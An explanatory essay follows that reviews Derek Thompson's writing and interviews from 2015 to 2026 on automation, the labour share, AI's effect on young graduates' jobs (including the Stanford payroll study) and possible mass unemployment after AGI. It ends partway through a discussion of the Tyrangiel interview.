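# Derek Thompson on AI, the future of work and AGI

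## From "A World Without Work" to "Abundance", 2015 to early 2025

Derek Thompson is an American journalist who covers economics, technology and the media. He was a staff writer at *The Atlantic* for most of his career. He hosts the podcast *Plain English*, writes a newsletter, and wrote *Abundance* (2025) with the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein. *Abundance* is about why the United States builds and invents too little. Work is one of his oldest subjects, and *On Work* (Penguin Random House) collects his Atlantic essays on automation, offices and leisure. He writes as a reporter who reads economists, and he often sets out other people's positions at length before giving his own.

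In 2015 Thompson joined a debate about technological unemployment, a lasting fall in the amount of paid work because machines do it instead. People have long feared this, but so far new jobs have replaced the old ones. Machines can also hurt workers without ending work, by reducing the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital. Optimists usually reason from earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which changed production across most of the economy and created some occupations while eliminating others. Those technologies would be a less reliable guide to the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all valuable cognitive work at least as well as people, because such a system could presumably do many of the new jobs too.

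### The 2015 essay

"A World Without Work", an Atlantic cover story of about 10,000 words, starts in Youngstown, Ohio. In September 1977 a steel company there announced that it would close a large mill, and within five years the city lost 50,000 jobs. Thompson went there to see what followed the lost wages. Depression, domestic abuse and suicide became more common, and a labour scholar at the local university told him that the cultural breakdown mattered more than the economic one. Thompson uses Youngstown as evidence of what happens to a place when it loses its work, whatever the cause. It is weak evidence about the effects of machines, since its steel jobs were lost largely to foreign competition.

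He then gives three reasons why the old fear might at last be coming true. One is that the labour share in 2015 was the lowest since the government began measuring it in the mid-twentieth century. Thompson cites the economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who traced about half of the decline to cheaper capital goods, especially computers. (Their estimate holds only if firms can replace people with machines fairly easily, and other economists doubt that.) He also compares AT&T, which was the most valuable American firm in 1964 and employed 758,611 people, with Google, which in 2015 was worth more after inflation but employed about 55,000.

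The next reason is that about one in six American men of prime working age, 25 to 54, were either unemployed or out of the labour force. The share neither working nor looking for work had doubled since the late 1970s and kept growing during the recovery from the 2008 recession, when it should have shrunk.

The last is the growing ability of software. Thompson relies on a 2013 forecast by Oxford researchers that machines might be able to do about half of American jobs within two decades. He points out that the country's most common occupations, including retail salesperson, cashier and office clerk, ranked as highly susceptible to automation. The forecast covered only what machines could technically do, not whether employers would find them worth buying.

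The historical record weighs against all this, and Thompson responds by comparing workers to horses. For centuries, new tools such as the plough made horses more productive and therefore more valuable. An observer in 1850 could have concluded that better technology always raises the demand for horses. Then the tractor, the car and the tank replaced them, and by the 1950s the number of horses and mules in America had fallen by about 90 percent. The comparison shows only that a long run of machines that help workers doesn't guarantee that a later machine won't replace them. It cannot show that people are near that point. Thompson grants that people can do far more than pull and carry, but he replies that most jobs use little of that range.

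The forecast in "A World Without Work" is more modest than the title may suggest. Thompson expected slow downward pressure on wages and on the share of prime-age people with full-time jobs, until a large minority of adults no longer counted on work as a central part of life. He did not think the United States was remotely likely to face 30 or 50 percent unemployment within a decade. He called the signs "murky and suggestive" and said the next couple of downturns would make them clearer, because employers do most of their restructuring in recessions.

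What would people without jobs do? Thompson describes three futures, which could overlap:

- **Consumption.** People spend the freed time on leisure. Some scholars welcome this, notably the historian Benjamin Hunnicutt, who regards the modern devotion to jobs as a recent and unhealthy habit.
- **Communal creativity.** People make things together outside the workplace. Thompson's model is a shared workshop in Columbus, Ohio, where members use common tools to build furniture, jewellery or machines.
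- **Contingency.** People piece together a living from short, irregular jobs. He found this one already under way in Youngstown.

Thompson doubts that leisure would satisfy most people, even with enough money, because a job also provides structure, company and a sense of being useful, which a cheque does not replace. He points to surveys of how jobless people use their days. They have more time than anyone to socialise, yet they report more isolation and spend much of their time watching television and sleeping. But these people live in a society that expects them to work. Some of their unhappiness may come from shame or from worry about money, and both might ease if joblessness were ordinary and paid. When asked for a modern community close to his ideal, Hunnicutt could not name one. Seliger (2015), in *A world without work might be totally awesome*, suggested the university, where most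 professors once earned enough to live on but did not get rich, and had other reasons to keep working.

The policies in the essay follow from the claim that people need both money and occupation. For the near term, Thompson favours job-sharing. A firm with 50 workers that needs a fifth less labour can cut everyone's hours by 20 percent instead of dismissing 10 people, so nobody loses contact with the labour market. Job-sharing does not stop the total amount of work from shrinking, so he thinks the government would eventually have to spread income too, through a universal basic income. This is a regular payment to every adult, which a heavier tax on capital could fund. To deal with idleness, he proposes a public online marketplace for paid tasks, such as tutoring or cleaning up after a disaster. The government could pay a flat rate to anyone who did some minimum amount of work through the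 site.

### Konczal's reply

The most substantial early criticism came within weeks, in the Roosevelt Institute's *The Hard Work of Taking Apart Post-Work Fantasy* (2015). Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2015) credits the piece to Mike Konczal. Konczal thought Thompson's article was probably the best of its kind and hoped it would be the last for a while.

He argues, among other things, that the scenario is improbable. A magazine in the 1850s could have correctly predicted that farming would shrink from 70 percent of the workforce to 20 percent over the next century, and then wrongly concluded that work was ending. He also accuses writers on the subject of treating globalisation and technology as one force, and of inferring that "technology will end work in the long run" from the claim that "technology has held down wages in recent decades". Wages depend on institutions as well as machines,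 so evidence that technology has held them down does little to show that it will end work.

The rest of Konczal's case would hold even if Thompson were right about the long-run decline of work. Konczal imagined that total hours worked in America had just peaked and would fall by 4 percent a year. After 34 years, about a quarter of the hours would remain (0.96 to the power of 34 is roughly 0.25). Even at that rate of decline, Americans would put in around 2 billion more years of work. The pay and conditions of that work matter a great deal, and he feared that liberals who expected robots to replace workers would stop fighting to improve them. Low wages might even delay automation, since employers have little reason to replace cheap workers.

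Konczal also objected that such stories skip the transition. Work can shrink because some people leave the labour force or because everyone works less, and these call for different policies. He thought the stories should focus on who owns the machines rather than on leisure. He saw no reason to expect generous redistribution if people's skills lost their value while the value of capital soared, and thought the resulting politics could be closer to fascism than to equality.

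Not all of this criticism applies to Thompson. Job-sharing explicitly favors shorter hours over fewer workers, a tax on capital to pay for a basic income at least begins to address ownership, and he does not present the contingent future as idyllic. But Konczal's criticism still holds on one point, because Thompson does not explain why owners who had just gained so much would consent to the tax.

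### How the three signs have fared

The labour share has fallen, as Thompson feared. The Bureau of Labor Statistics computes it by dividing the pay and benefits of workers in a sector by the value of the sector's output. GDN Online reported that it fell from 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.9 percent in the second, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives the revised figure. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* puts the share at 63.9 percent in early 2000. In the Bureau's *Business Sector* (2026) series, which also includes farms, the share fell at an annual rate of 2.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026. A Commerce Department measure, which compares pay and benefits with gross domestic income, has also fallen. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income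 falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

The cause is harder to establish. Most of the decline since 2000 came before AI was in wide commercial use. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, puts the share at 55.3 percent a year before his June article, by which point it had already fallen about eight and a half points. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the long-run causes. Scheid attributes at least part of the recent drop to AI adoption, in a period when productivity and inflation were both rising.

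The labour share equals the labour cost of a unit of output divided by the price of that unit. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) found that unit labour costs rose by 1.4 percent over the year to the second quarter, but the labour share fell because prices rose faster. Firms that replaced workers with software could produce that pattern, but so could firms that simply raised their prices.

Employment, by contrast, has risen. When Thompson wrote, about 77 percent of Americans aged 25 to 54 had jobs. By early 2020 the figure was above 80 percent, and it returned to that level after the pandemic and was still there in 2025. The share of prime-age men without work fell from one in six to roughly one in seven. Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* put unemployment at 4.4 percent in February 2026, and HRD America's report on the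 November figures put it at 4.0 percent. Thompson had expected pressure on both pay and the amount of work. Workers' share of income did shrink, but the proportion of prime-age people in work mostly grew for a decade, which is close to the distinction Konczal drew in 2015.

There has been only one recession since the essay, and it was unusual. Employers cut more than 20 million jobs in March and April 2020 and unemployment approached 15 percent, but it had fallen back to about 4 percent by early 2022. Hours worked rose at an annual rate of 37.1 percent in the third quarter of 2020, according to investingLive's *US nonfarm productivity for 3Q (F) +4.6% vs. +4.9% estimate* (2020). If employers generally use recessions to replace people with machines permanently, many of those jobs should not have come back.

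But lockdowns caused this slump, and many of the jobless were on furlough from employers who meant to call them back. investingLive's *US Q3 prelim nonfarm productivity +4.9% vs +5.6% expected* (2020) warned at the time that the closing and reopening made it impossible to separate signal from noise in the productivity figures. The government also spent on a scale with few precedents. Klein and Thompson (2025) write in *Abundance* that Washington chose to risk inflation rather than mass joblessness, and succeeded. The problem afterwards was too much demand, and officials wanted shipping companies to hire more truckers. So 2020 counts somewhat against the 2015 thesis, but it is a poor test of what firms would do in an ordinary downturn, and a worse test of what they would do with the AI of 2026.

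Of the signs Thompson cited, software has changed the most. The Oxford forecast he used ranked cashier and clerk jobs among the most likely to be automated. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the most visible progress has been in writing, analysis and programming, which are mostly done by people with degrees. That is why the debate over AI and jobs reopened in 2025 with a focus on young graduates.

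### Workism and the shorter week

Before that happened, Thompson had returned to the part of his essay about meaning. *Workism Is Making Americans Miserable* (Thompson, 2019) starts with John Maynard Keynes's failed 1930 prediction that people in the twenty-first century would work 15 hours a week. From 1950 to 2012, the average German or Dutch employee's working year shrank by roughly 40 percent, while the average American's shrank by only a tenth. The rich departed furthest from the forecast. In 1980 the highest-earning American men worked fewer hours than men on middle and low incomes, but by 2005 the richest tenth of married men had the longest average workweek.

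Thompson calls the cause workism, which he defines as the belief that work is not only necessary for production but also "the centerpiece of one's identity and life's purpose", and that any policy to improve people's lives must always encourage more work. He says a job remains a necessity for poorer Americans, but among the college-educated elite it has taken over some of the functions of a religion. He cites a Pew survey in which 95 percent of teenagers said that a job or career they enjoyed would be extremely or very important to them as adults, ahead of helping people in need (81 percent) and marriage (47 percent). He includes himself, admitting that a bout of writer's block can upset every part of his life. He speculates that disappointed hopes for work might explain higher rates of depression and anxiety.

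AI gets little space in the essay. Thompson writes that automation and AI "may soon threaten the labor force" while American welfare has come to depend more on having a job, and that machine intelligence was not ready to run factories or care for the sick. The essay matters more for how it revises his earlier argument. In 2015 he seemed to treat the need for work as a fairly fixed fact about people, which the state would have to satisfy with a marketplace of tasks. By 2019 he treats much of it as a product of culture and law, which can change. He still holds that most people without any work, paid or unpaid, tend to be miserable. But he now wants to make work less central, and he recommends basic income, parental leave, child care subsidies and child allowances because they would make long hours less necessary. A society where work was less central would have less to fear from automation,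 provided the money reached people.

*Abundance* assumes that it does. Klein and Thompson open the book with a day in 2050, when there is cheap clean energy, desalinated water and drone delivery. AI has made most people productive enough to finish what used to be a week's work in a few days, and they spend the time saved on holidays and long weekends. Klein and Thompson write that "less work has not meant less pay," because AI was built from humanity's pooled knowledge and everyone therefore gets a share of what it earns. They credit AI together with labour rights and economic reforms, and say later in the introduction that the same technologies could speed up inequality and despair under bad policies and institutions.

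The scene describes a future that the authors want but do not predict. AI is a minor topic in the book, which is mainly about housing, energy, transport and health. Thompson said in Publishers Weekly's *A Path Forward for Liberals* that the idea began with medical supplies, housing and energy in a 2022 Atlantic article, and widened to science and technology during the reporting. Still, the scene differs greatly from Youngstown. Everyone keeps a job and works fewer hours, as in the firm of 50 that cuts hours instead of staff, but here nobody loses pay. When the book came out, the labour share had been falling for most of the previous 25 years, and the introduction names no tax, fund or law that would distribute the profits of AI from the companies that own it to everyone else.

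## Is AI taking jobs from young graduates? Thompson's changing answer, 2025 and 2026

Between April 2025 and April 2026, Thompson changed his mind three times about whether AI was taking jobs from young graduates. He wrote down his reasons each time and usually named the people who had persuaded him, so readers can check each change against the evidence he had.

### The April 2025 essay

Thompson published *Something Alarming Is Happening to the Job Market* in The Atlantic in April 2025. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had reported that conditions for recent college graduates had become noticeably worse in a few months and that 5.8 percent of them were unemployed, an unusually high rate. Thompson offered three explanations and thought each might be partly true.

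One possibility was that the job market for young people had never fully recovered from the pandemic, or even from the 2008 recession. When inflation returned, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates, and white-collar employers, especially technology firms, were among the hardest hit. Programming's share of vacancies on Indeed, a job site, had fallen by more than half since 2022. Another possibility was that a degree had lost some of its advantage. The gap in lifetime earnings between college and high-school graduates stopped widening around 2010. The third was that firms had begun to use AI for work they once gave to new graduates. The Harvard economist David Deming told Thompson that this work consists largely of reading, synthesising information and producing reports, all of which generative AI can do.

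As evidence for the AI explanation, Thompson cited what he called the recent-grad gap, the unemployment rate of the whole labour force minus that of recent graduates. Young graduates had almost always done better than the average worker, but the gap was now at its lowest in at least four decades. Thompson wrote that one would expect this if firms were replacing young workers with machines, but he also gave reasons for doubt. Productivity had not surged, a New York Fed survey of firms had found a negligible effect of AI on hiring, and LinkedIn's chief economist saw no clear sign of displacement. He concluded that the market was "flashing a yellow light".

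That was a fair reading, but the gap was a poor way to choose between his explanations, because both AI and a degree that no longer sets people apart would shrink it.

### The case against, summer 2025

Others soon made stronger versions of the claim. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Several analysts then examined the data more closely. Martha Gimbel, who directs the Budget Lab at Yale, noticed that most of the change in Thompson's graph came before generative AI. The economics writer Noah Smith took up her point in a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on the economics of AI* (2025). He added that the unemployment gap between people with bachelor's degrees and people with only a high school education had barely changed in decades.

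The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, compared occupations by AI exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks current AI can do or help with. Its economists measured exposure in five ways and found no meaningful effect on employment with any of them. According to a 2026 Brookings review of the research, they also found that unemployment had risen less among workers in the more exposed occupations. John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* reported that entry-level hiring in technology seemed to be recovering. In *Stop pretending you know what AI does to the economy*, Smith (2025) wrote that AI had not yet had a detectable negative effect on the job market, but that this could change.

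That August, in the newsletter post *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People Just Got Stronger*, Thompson recalled that he had considered the debate "well and truly settled" and had thought AI was probably not taking jobs from young graduates.

### The Stanford payroll study

A paper by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reopened the question. Most of Thompson's August post is his interview with Brynjolfsson and Chandar about the paper.

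The economists used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the latest version of the paper, uses a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, mainly using ratings of each occupation's tasks by OpenAI's GPT-4 model. They then tracked employment in each group by age band, starting before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Employment fell among people aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs such as software development and customer service, but there was no such fall among older workers in exposed jobs. Entry-level employment grew among home health aides, whose work is physical and hard for AI to do.

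Young people in exposed jobs might simply work for firms that had a bad few years, such as technology companies that hired too many people during the pandemic. To account for this, the economists compared different jobs within the same firm, so a company that cut every kind of job by a tenth would not affect the result. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell 13 percent relative to the least exposed. The method cannot rule out other causes that affect some occupations more than others within a firm, as remote work might.

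Thompson asked why other researchers had found nothing. Chandar himself had seen no major disruption in exposed jobs a few months earlier, when he used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. He explained that the survey works well for the whole economy but includes very few software engineers aged 22 to 25, so random variation can hide a large change among them. ADP's records cover enough people to track such small groups.

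Thompson was particularly interested in the distinction between automation, where AI does a task in a worker's place, and augmentation, where it helps the worker do it. The economists drew this distinction from Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude, its AI model. Use counts as automation if people mostly hand the task over, and as augmentation if they mostly ask questions, learn or get feedback. Young people's employment fell substantially in occupations where automation was common, such as accounting and software engineering, but not where augmentation was. This is perhaps the most suggestive result in the paper, because a general slump would not obviously cause such a split. Still, the data describe how people use Claude, and an employer may not have cut a job just because people hand some of its tasks to a chatbot.

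Brynjolfsson's tentative explanation for the age pattern was that language models learn from what people have written down, which overlaps heavily with what students learn in classrooms. Experienced workers, he suggested, rely more on knowledge that nobody has written down. He also told Thompson that the study was "not a causal test", because the researchers had not assigned AI to some firms and withheld it from others.

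Thompson moved back towards his first instinct. He called the paper the most compelling evidence so far that AI was affecting young workers, but he qualified this effect with "just maybe" when he listed AI's present effects at the end of the post.

### Back to doubt

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) raised their estimate of the relative decline to 16 percent in a November 2025 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. In February 2026, the same economists answered two objections in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). Some critics had attributed the decline to the rise in interest rates that began in early 2022. The economists replied that AI-exposed jobs are on average less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. Construction, for example, depends heavily on interest rates but has little exposure to AI. They partly accepted the second objection, which concerned timing.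 With controls for each firm, the decline became notable only in 2024, so they attributed the earlier losses at least partly to something other than AI.

That concession makes the explanation more plausible, because it no longer requires firms to have replaced junior staff within months of ChatGPT's release. But the concession also means that AI cannot explain the whole fall since 2022.

By then Thompson had reversed his view. In *The Doomsday Scenario for AI and Jobs*, Thompson (2026) wrote on 13 February that it was hard to see any effect of AI in the current labour market. Twelve days later, in *Nobody Knows Anything*, he wrote that economists had struggled to find solid evidence of an effect in official data. He again cited the Economic Innovation Group and Burn-Murdoch, and added the journalist Josh Tyrangiel, whose sources mostly wanted to "punch holes" in the Stanford paper.

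In April 2026 he returned to the subject on *Plain English*. His notes to the episode, *The Job Market for Young People Is Brutal*, sum up the year: he first thought yes, some economists persuaded him of no, others of yes, and then other people of no again. "Clear as mud," he added. (His first answer had really been "possibly".)

His guest was Rogé Karma, who writes about economics for The Atlantic. Karma put unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 at close to 6 percent, against about 4 percent for the whole workforce, and said the graduates' rate had risen nearly twice as fast since 2022. But he blamed a general shortage of hiring, which he calls the Big Freeze. Employers were hiring at the lowest rate since 2010, when unemployment was near 10 percent. Normally, when people change jobs, others move up to replace them, which eventually opens entry-level jobs for new graduates. In the freeze,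 few people lose their jobs, but few leave them either. Thompson compared the job market to a full hotel, which is comfortable for its guests but has no room for anyone else.

Karma (2026), in *The job market for young people is brutal. Is AI to blame?*, goes further and calls the evidence that AI is to blame a "statistical mirage". Official figures count people as unemployed only if they have looked for work in the past four weeks. The economists Adam Ozimek and Nathan Goldschlag found that many young people without degrees had stopped looking, so their unemployment rate understated how badly they were doing. When they instead measured employment among everyone aged 25 and under, except full-time students, they found that those without degrees had fared worse than graduates since 2023. If AI were the main problem, graduates would more likely have fared worse.

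Karma thinks employers first held on to staff because they remembered the constant job-switching of the pandemic years. They then faced uncertainty about a possible recession, the 2024 election, tariffs and war. New graduates take time to become useful, so firms that cannot predict the year ahead tend to put off hiring them.

Some of his other evidence is weaker. He points out that more software developers have jobs than ever, but that number covers all ages, and the Stanford economists found a decline only among the young. He also cites figures showing that unemployment among young workers rose most in the least exposed occupations. Those figures classify people by their last job, so graduates who have never had one are not counted under any occupation. If AI reduces employment mainly by stopping firms from hiring beginners, these figures will miss much of the effect.

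### What a 19 percent gap means

The Stanford economists updated their results in August 2026. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), reports no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4 percent. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations.

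A gap of this kind can come mostly from growth elsewhere, so it is easy to mistake for a loss. Suppose that exposed and unexposed occupations each employ 100 young people, then exposed employment falls to 94 while unexposed employment rises to 116. The exposed group is now 19 percent below the other (94/116 ≈ 0.81), mostly because the unexposed group gained 16 jobs. The exposed group lost only 6, and the two groups together employ 10 more young people than before.

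In the actual figures, employment of young people fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three (0.89 divided by 1.10 is again about 0.81). Overall, employment in the age group fell by about 2 percent. Thompson blurred the difference between an absolute and a relative decline when he wrote, in both August 2025 and February 2026, that young workers in highly exposed jobs had experienced a 13 percent decline in employment. Chandar had told him that the decline was relative to the least exposed jobs.

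A simple comparison of employment totals shows that the gap has widened by four points since July 2025, from 15 to 19 percent. The earlier figures of 13 and 16 percent are not directly comparable with the 19 percent because they included the controls for each firm.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues are open about the problems that remain:

- **Education.** Exposed occupations employ more graduates. Once the economists take account of this, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from about 18 percent to 9, and in a second sample from 19 to 6, which is no longer statistically significant. Something else may have gone wrong for graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. Or education may be the channel through which AI does its damage, if it replaces the kind of knowledge people get from college. These data cannot separate the two.
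- **Earlier trends.** Exposed jobs boomed in the pandemic relative to other jobs and then fell back. By November 2022 they had roughly returned to their old position, so the later decline is more than the end of a boom.
- **Firm controls.** After the economists improved the way they process the data, the estimates that compare jobs within a firm still pointed the same way but became more sensitive to technical choices. Those estimates had been a large part of what made the paper persuasive in 2025.
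- **Other data.** Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 percent in the ADP sample but only about 2 percent in the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey than the monthly one. The survey's figure could easily be zero. In professional, information and financial services the two sources agree closely, at 23 and 21 percent. Most of the disagreement is in education, health and public administration, and changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may account for part of it.

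The gap therefore looks real in white-collar industries, but its national size and AI's contribution to it are uncertain.

### Low hiring and remote work

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* series makes the fullest case that young graduates are suffering from low hiring across the whole economy. The hires rate, which is the number of people hired in a month as a percentage of employment, fell by 0.8 percentage points between 2023 and 2026. It is now about where it was in 2013 and 2014, a slightly milder comparison than Karma's, which was with 2010. Hiring fell less in the industries that employ many young graduates than in the economy overall, and it fell most in leisure and hospitality, where AI can do little of the work. The information sector, where people have looked hardest for the effects of AI, shrank by 8.5 percent after 2023, but it employs only 2.3 percent of young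 graduates.

The institute made a similar comparison by occupation. Young graduates work in jobs far more exposed to AI than those held by young people without degrees, yet unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups. If AI were causing the weak market, unemployment should have risen more among the graduates.

This is good evidence about why the job market is weak for young people in general, but it is less useful against the Stanford result. The institute compares graduates with non-graduates and one broad industry with another, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare detailed occupations among people of the same age. Low hiring could explain most of the rise in graduate unemployment while AI still pushed young people out of particular jobs, such as programming and customer service.

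The freeze might produce part of the Stanford gap without AI. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people enter them later, and employment at ages 22 to 25 depends heavily on new hiring. When hiring slows everywhere, those jobs lose young workers faster than others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues confirm that the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than from more people leaving or losing their jobs. But they also find a similar gap in jobs that need no degree and among people aged 18 to 21, which makes the freeze alone a less likely explanation.

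Remote work is the other serious explanation. Deming, who had supplied the argument that AI was responsible in Thompson's first essay, preferred the remote-work explanation by August 2026. He told Gaines (2026), in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job*, that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. Beginners are harder to train remotely, so firms with remote jobs have more reason to look for experienced people. When the Stanford economists control for how often an occupation offers work from home, the gap they measure shrinks only from about 18 to 15 percent. Other researchers, using professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much more.

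Gaines also spoke to Anders Humlum, an economist at the University of Chicago, who cited a study of more than 21,000 American firms. Those that invested most in AI increased their entry-level staff by 12 percent in the two years after adopting it. This is evidence against the idea that AI simply replaces entry-level workers, but firms that are already growing may also be the most willing to buy new software.

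Graduate unemployment hardly moved between spring 2025 and June 2026, although AI became far more capable. The New York Fed's rate went from 5.8 percent, which had alarmed Thompson, to 5.7 percent. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) checked whether unemployment had jumped among 2026 graduates. They used Current Population Survey data through August, because graduate unemployment is highest in summer, and also counted people who wanted a job but were not searching. They found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees.

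### "Describe the present accurately"

At the end of the August 2025 post, Thompson argued that predicting the future is impossible, so he tries to describe the present accurately, which he thinks is the best a writer can do. In his view, most people rely on outdated accounts of the world, so someone who notices what is happening now will look to them like a prophet. He expected "many more turns of this wheel" in the debate about AI and jobs.

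By that standard, his change of mind in August 2025 was his best. He had new data on a group that the older data could barely measure, asked the researchers why their result differed from everyone else's, and published their warning about causes. He had been too confident when he earlier concluded that the matter was settled, because he had relied largely on surveys that were too small to settle it.

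Thompson's return to doubt in February 2026 is harder to defend. He cited findings from the Economic Innovation Group and the *Financial Times* that he had already considered in August, before deciding that the Stanford paper outweighed them. Tyrangiel's interviews were new, but the Stanford estimate had since grown. Economists had found little evidence of an effect in the official data, but those data were mostly of the kind that Chandar had told him could not show it. Karma gave him better reasons for doubt in April, especially the finding about young people without degrees, though that finding is mainly evidence about why young people in general are struggling. Thompson kept asking whether AI was taking young people's jobs and getting a yes or a no, while the research increasingly supported a narrower answer, that most workers are unaffected but young people in certain occupations are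 falling behind for reasons that may include AI.

Thompson's 2025 headlines were stronger than his evidence. The Atlantic essay opens with something "potentially alarming", but its title omits "potentially", and its subtitle, "A new sign that AI is competing with college grads", presents one of three explanations as the finding. Magazine writers often don't choose their own headlines, but the August newsletter was Thompson's own publication, and its title refers to evidence that AI "is destroying jobs", above an interview in which Brynjolfsson says he has shown only a correlation. The 2026 titles are more careful. "Nobody Knows Anything" makes no claim about jobs, and "The Job Market for Young People Is Brutal" describes the present without naming a cause.

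## Could AI cause lasting mass unemployment? Interviews from November 2025 to May 2026

Thompson asked three guests on *Plain English* whether AI systems more capable than today's could leave a large part of the population permanently without paid work. He interviewed the economist Anton Korinek in November 2025, the journalist Josh Tyrangiel in February 2026 and the economist Alex Imas in May 2026. In the first two interviews he mostly drew out other people's arguments, but he had taken a side by the time he spoke to Imas.

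### Korinek on wages after AGI

Thompson had just made several episodes about what would happen if AI turned out to be a bubble. In *How Superintelligent AI Could Upend Work and Politics*, he started from the opposite premise, that the companies succeed in building AGI. He interviewed Korinek, who teaches at the University of Virginia and sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council. Thompson asked why anyone should believe executives who have to impress investors to survive, and Korinek conceded that AGI was still a bet, though one he took seriously.

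Korinek explained his view of wages in a lecture the following month, *The economics of transformative AI*. Better technology and more machines both tend to raise pay by making workers more productive. Automation lowers pay, because an employer who can use a machine has no reason to pay a person more than the machine costs. As long as many tasks still require people, workers can gain overall, since they are scarce and every new machine makes them more useful. In a simulation from a paper Korinek wrote with a colleague, almost all the early gains from automation went to workers. Once machines could do about 80 percent of tasks, wages plummeted and the gains went to the owners of capital.

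The 80 percent comes from the numbers he put into the model, so it isn't a forecast. But if the model's general shape is right, workers do well until shortly before the collapse, so good wages and full employment today are weak evidence of what comes later.

Korinek also thinks the number of jobs is a poor guide beyond the short term, because most adults need to work and will accept lower pay if they have to. When demand for labour falls, some people lose their jobs at first, but eventually wages drop until employers want to hire them again. On this view, AI could impoverish workers without causing lasting mass unemployment.

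Technologists often predict that AI will make nearly everything cheap, which might reduce the harm to workers. Korinek replies that workers gain only if the prices of what they buy fall faster than their wages. He doubts this will happen, because food takes a lot of energy to produce and he expects wages to fall faster than energy prices.

Prices would not all fall together, either. Thompson and Korinek discussed Baumol's cost disease, which means that services that resist automation grow dearer relative to everything else. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but barbers' pay has had to keep up with pay in industries where productivity soared, so haircuts cost more relative to manufactured goods. AI that could do only cognitive work might do the same for nursing or plumbing. Korinek puts purely cognitive work at just 10 to 20 percent of the economy, and he would not expect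 a dramatic takeoff in growth until machines could do physical work too. (The episode's description also contrasts "quiet AGI" with "loud AGI", but does not define either.)

The two also talked about policies that might prevent an "AGI Great Depression". Korinek had described his proposals that autumn in *Anton Korinek*, an interview with Sablik (2025) for the Richmond Fed's magazine. He wants governments to plan for the radical scenarios now and activate the plans if evidence shows they are needed. His most concrete proposals concern taxes. Roughly two-thirds of income comes from labour, and probably more than two-thirds of tax revenue does, so a collapse in wages would drain government revenue just as people needed help. Korinek would shift taxes towards consumption and eventually, if human consumption became a small part of the economy, towards the capital behind the AI systems. Like Thompson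 in 2015, he does not explain how to get the owners' consent, though he observed in the lecture that the big winners never want to share what they won.

Korinek answers Thompson's old worry about idleness with a thought experiment in which robots can do any job for a penny a day and the only remaining reason to work is the sense of meaning it gives people. Those who cared about meaning would keep working for almost nothing, as many retired volunteers happily do, so the state would not need to intervene. It would have a reason to intervene if people misjudged what work does for them, or if the benefit depended on other people turning up too, as the company of colleagues does. This is a better reason for something like Thompson's public marketplace for tasks than the general claim that people need to be busy.

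### Tyrangiel and the argument from history

Tyrangiel had just written an Atlantic cover story arguing that America was not ready for what AI would do to jobs. Thompson asked him to consider three scenarios: AI displaces few workers, many workers slowly, or many workers very fast.

Thompson used the spreadsheet to illustrate the mildest scenario. Everyone now works with spreadsheets, he said, though journalists might once have predicted that Excel would leave nobody doing so. Tyrangiel gave the example of doctors, who save an hour or two a day when software takes their notes. That could keep more of them in the profession, and the records could create work for people who analyse health data.

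The best-known forecast of fast displacement is the one Amodei gave Axios in 2025. He warned of the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs, as Korinek recounted, and of unemployment between 10 and 20 percent in one to five years, which leaves the forecast open until 2030. *Optimism, on Schedule*, a newsletter by scarlataj, reported that by May 2026 Amodei was talking about AI making the same workers ten times as productive, and linked the change of tone to Anthropic's expected stock market listing. Thompson had suspected AI executives of exaggerating the power of their products to attract investors. If the need to attract investors can explain both the alarm and the reassurance, it doesn't help much in deciding which to believe.

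Thompson told Tyrangiel that the strongest reason to expect little or slow displacement was history. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, but it did not reach half of American households until the 1940s. Electricity took four or five decades to spread. Tyrangiel explained that some factory owners had built their factories over a steam engine in the basement and preferred to wait until the old equipment wore out.

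This evidence is about how fast people adopt a technology, not how fast it displaces workers. The telephone industry offers a closer comparison. Imas later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that automatic switching took about 20 years, from 1920 to 1940, to replace telephone operators, even though the technology already existed. The operators found other work, but mostly at lower pay. This history supports the idea that displacement is slow, but it also shows that slow displacement can hurt workers.

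Thompson himself acknowledged one reason this time might be different. Pew surveys suggest that between half and 70 percent of Americans use AI every week, and light bulbs were not that widely used three years after Edison's patent. Tyrangiel then gave two more reasons.

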